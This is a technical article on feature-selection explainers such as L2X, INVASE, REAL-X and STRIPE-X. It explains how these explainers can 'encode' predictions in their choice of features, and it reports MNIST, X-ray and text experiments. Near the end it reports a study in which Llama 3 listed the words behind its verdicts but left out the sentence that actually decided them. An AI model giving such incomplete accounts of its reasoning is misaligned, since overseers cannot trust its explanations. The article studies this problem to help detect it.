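Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary from one input to the next. INVASE's selector gives each feature its own probability of being selected, and the training objective charges a price λ for every selected feature:

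$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log g(x_S,y)-\lambda\,|S|\bigr]$$

Here $g(x_S,y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct output $y$ given only the selected features. (A third network, which reads the whole input, makes training more stable without changing this objective.) If λ is 0.2, a feature that raises this probability from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth selecting because it adds 0.25 to the log probability, but one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 is not, because it adds only 0.05.

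On the two datasets above, only 1.3% and 1.1% of INVASE's selections were irrelevant, so it largely solved the problem of superfluous features. But it found only slightly more of the relevant features than L2X did (80.6% and 86.3%, compared with 78.5% and 81.0%). The user also has to choose λ instead of K, which may not be easier.

A large K doesn't necessarily spoil L2X's ranking of words, which is what the beer-review test measures. During training, L2X's K draws can land on the same word. If K is 23 and 23 words have equal chances, each word is missing from 36% of the selections, so the predictor receives only about 15 different words at a time. If one word's chance per draw rises to 12%, it is missing from only 5% of the selections. Training therefore favors giving a decisive word a higher score than the others. This advantage disappears if the predictor can predict the output just as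 well from the other words, which is more likely when there are many of them.

### A perfect score from an empty explanation

Suppose a target model distinguishes photos of cats from photos of dogs, and every photo has the same gray border. L2X has to explain each prediction with a single pixel. The selector reads the whole photo, so it can learn to recognize the animal itself and then pick a pixel from the border:

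| Target model's output | Selected pixel | Pixel's value | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | left border | gray | cat |
| dog | right border | gray | dog |

The predictor receives an image that is zero except at one gray pixel. It can read the answer from the pixel's position, so it is always right and L2X's objective reaches its maximum. But the pixel is gray in every photo and contains no information about the animal. A user would see a dot on the border and learn nothing about why the target model answered "dog".

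This is encoding, in which an explainer conveys the prediction through its choice of features. It resembles the handshakes that can occur inside a selector-predictor network, but here the code is in the explainer and the target model may be entirely normal. Encoding is possible because L2X trains the selector and the predictor together, so the predictor can learn to interpret whatever code the selector starts to use.

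Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding can be the best solution. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, an explainer that is penalized for each feature it selects does best by selecting at most one. When the class is uncertain, different selections can stand for different probabilities. L2X has no penalty per feature, but Jethani and colleagues argue that it has the same problem when the user sets K to the smallest number of features that gives good predictions.

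### One pixel per digit

To see whether this happens in practice, Jethani and colleagues trained several explainers on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With K = 1, L2X's predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network given the complete images.

They then gave the selected pixels to a separate network, EVAL-X, which had learned to recognize digits from random subsets of the pixels. During training, each pixel had a one-half probability of being kept, regardless of the image, so the choice of pixels revealed nothing about the digit and EVAL-X had to rely on their values. It identified 11.4% of the digits from L2X's selections, about as many as it would have by guessing.

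Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the explainer's own predictor in the same way. The predictor learns from random subsets, and the selector then has to find features that this predictor can use. (The two can also train side by side, as long as the predictor never learns from the selector's choices.) As a control, they built BASE-X, which closely follows REAL-X but trains the predictor on the selector's choices:

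| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. INVASE may have scored low for another reason, since it selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization.

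The results were similar for chest X-rays, where the task was to recognize an enlarged heart. With K = 10, L2X's predictor was right in 75.0% of cases, but EVAL-X was right in only 54.0% with the same selections. About half the images showed the condition, so guessing would be right about half the time. Two radiologists ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. The ranking measures plausibility, but L2X's selections would be hard to defend on other grounds given the EVAL-X result.

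These experiments don't show how often L2X encodes under ordinary settings. For the images, Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest K that kept accuracy within 5% of a full-input network's, a rule that favors an explainer with an efficient code. The explainers also learned from the images' labels rather than from a target model's outputs, although L2X's training works the same way with either. EVAL-X trains on random subsets that contain 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so it practically never trains on a single pixel alone. Its predictions for L2X's selections are therefore extrapolations, though no network could identify ten digits from one background pixel.

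### Can L2X encode in text?

For film reviews, Chen and colleagues gave L2X a predictor that averages the vectors of the selected words. Averaging discards the words' positions, so the selector can't use a code based on position, but it could still signal the class with punctuation marks. Camburu used L2X's published implementation for text, so the same probably applies to the beer reviews. L2X's top tokens for the "gorgeous" review include "and" and a comma, which is consistent with a code but doesn't prove there is one.

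Chen and colleagues have some evidence that L2X's word choices are not purely a private code for the class. When they gave the target model only the ten words that L2X had selected, it predicted the same class as it did for the full review in over 90% of cases. The target model wasn't trained with the selector, so it couldn't have learned to decode a private code. However, an explainer can also signal the class with words that any model understands.

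In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such an explainer. It takes the target model's predicted class for a film review and returns the words in the review that are most typical of that class in the training data. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the target model on full reviews. By the paper's 10% cutoff, EVAL-X failed to detect the encoding. With 100 words, it reached 92.4%.

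This explainer uses only the predicted class from the target model. It would give two models the same explanation whenever they predicted the same class, even if one relied on the acting and the other on the plot. A good EVAL-X score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Features that decide which other features matter

A selector can also encode information in its choice of features when the features themselves are sensible. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, an image of the heart is informative. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. L2X can select the heart image for one patient and the X-ray for another without ever selecting the troponin value. The predictor can infer from the type of image whether troponin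 was abnormal, but the user doesn't learn that the blood test mattered.

The eleventh number in the artificial datasets plays the same role as troponin. L2X selected it in only 24.3% of the examples in the first dataset and 61.5% in the second, whereas REAL-X selected it every time. In the second dataset, when L2X omits the eleventh number, it frees one of its five places for an irrelevant number. This accounts for about 8 of the 19 percentage points of irrelevant selections, so the rest must have other causes.

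Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a definition. Let $x_v$ be the features in a subset $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the explainer selects exactly this subset and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$P(y\mid x_v,\;E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v)$$

In words, we learn more about the output from the fact that the explainer chose these features than from their values. (The paper's definition is slightly more general and requires that $y$ and $E_v$ be dependent given $x_v$.) For the gray pixel on the left border, the probability of "dog" is 0.5 given its value but 0 given that the explainer selected it.

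Puli and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The output copies $a$ if $c$ is 1 and $b$ if $c$ is 0, but is flipped one time in ten. Suppose an explainer shows only the coin that the output copied. Someone who knows this rule can predict the output with 90% accuracy. Someone who sees only that $a$ is 1 doesn't know whether $a$ mattered. The probability that the output is 1 is then

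$$\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.7$$

The gap between 0.9 and 0.7 comes from $c$, which the explanation hides.

### A test for encoding, and REAL-X's failure

EVAL-X can be scored by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the true output. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score is never encoding. But an encoding explanation can still score higher than one that doesn't encode, as the coins show. They therefore subtract a penalty, which is α times the mutual information between $y$ and $E_v$ given the values of the selected features. They name the result STRIPE-X and set α to 20. If all the probabilities are known exactly, the scores for the coins are:

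| What the explainer shows | EVAL-X score | Mutual information | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the coin that the output copied | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| only the coin that the output copied | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| always $a$ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| always $c$ | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Guessing scores −0.69 here, the logarithm of one half. A STRIPE-X score below this indicates encoding. ROAR, which removes the selected features and retrains, cannot detect the encoding in this example. Without the coin that the output copied, no network can predict the output better than chance, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation its best score.

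REAL-X also encodes. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, two of which showed animals. The color of the other two determined which animal set the label. REAL-X could select one patch, and for every image it picked the animal that set the label and left out the color. It did the same for at least 80% of the inputs in a simulation with five features and the same structure.

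This seems to contradict Jethani and colleagues' result that REAL-X always selects the deciding feature. The results probably differ because REAL-X could select as many features as it needed in their tests. With a limit of one, it couldn't select both the color and the animal. Its objective is essentially the EVAL-X score with a limit on the number of features. For the coins, the highest score available with one feature is −0.44, and reaching it requires encoding. A K that is too small can therefore cause encoding even when the predictor has trained on random subsets.

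The penalty catches such cases only if the networks that estimate it are accurate. With α = 20, an error of 0.01 in the estimated mutual information changes the score by 0.2. On the patch images, the rule REAL-X learned scored −0.87, not far below the threshold.

Encoding can also happen without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the large language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list all the words it had based its answer on. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

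### One explainer for every input

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new explanation for each input and use as many queries for an unusual review as for a typical one. L2X trains a single selector to do well on average. Suppose that one beer review in a thousand contains the word "skunky" and that the target model relies on it. If the selector never selects the word, and this lowers the predictor's log probability by 1 in those reviews, the average over all reviews falls by only 0.001. A slight improvement on ordinary reviews can easily outweigh that loss.

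The same pooling also helps L2X, because it can use thousands of reviews to learn which words tend to matter and doesn't depend on a fresh random sample of masks for each one. It should therefore do best on inputs that resemble many others. Chen et al. and Jethani et al. report averages over all their test examples, so their results don't show how much worse L2X is on rare ones.

L2X can also err because its predictor uses a subset differently from the target model. Suppose the earlier network, which responds only to "red", is applied to reviews where "red" and "ruby" always occur together. L2X's predictor can infer the output from either word, so with K = 1 nothing in training favors selecting "red" over "ruby". This error can occur without any encoding and with an accurate predictor, because L2X selects words that are informative about the output, which the target model may not have used.

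REAL-X's predictor has a harder task, because it must handle any subset of the features. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual way of marking missing features makes this difficult. Suppose that the output is $x^2$, that $x$ is a random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that a 0 marks a missing value. For $x = 0.01$, the predictor should return 0.0001. For an input of 0, which means that $x$ is missing, it should return the average of $x^2$, which is 1. Its output would have to jump from almost 0 to 1 at a single point, and neural networks are bad at approximating such jumps. The problem is probably milder for text, because hardly any word has a vector of zeros.

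Jethani and colleagues recommend marking missing features with a number that doesn't occur in the data. But when Senetaire and colleagues tried numbers from −10 to 9 on one of the artificial datasets, both the selections and the accuracy were much worse for numbers outside the range −1 to 1.

They propose filling the gaps with random but realistic values and averaging the predictor's outputs, in a framework called LEX. To compare the approaches, they placed a handwritten digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order. The label was the digit, so they counted every pixel selected from the clothing as an error. When the explainers selected about 10% of the pixels, LEX made fewer of these errors with realistic values than with L2X's or REAL-X's method of filling gaps. With realistic values, it also made fewer errors than LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict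 Shapley values in one pass. On photos of faces, where the task was to recognize a smile, realistic values made little difference.

The comparison with LIME and SHAP is not quite fair. LEX's selector and predictor were trained together on the labels, while LIME and SHAP explained a separate network trained on complete images. That network may have used the clothing to tell which side the digit was on, in which case an explainer would have been right to highlight the clothing.

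Ra-NEM, the pixel-ranking explainer from 2026, doesn't depend on one K. The target model scores its selections and stays unchanged, so it can't learn a code. But Ra-NEM still uses a single network for all inputs, and Møller and colleagues didn't test it on a target model with known features.
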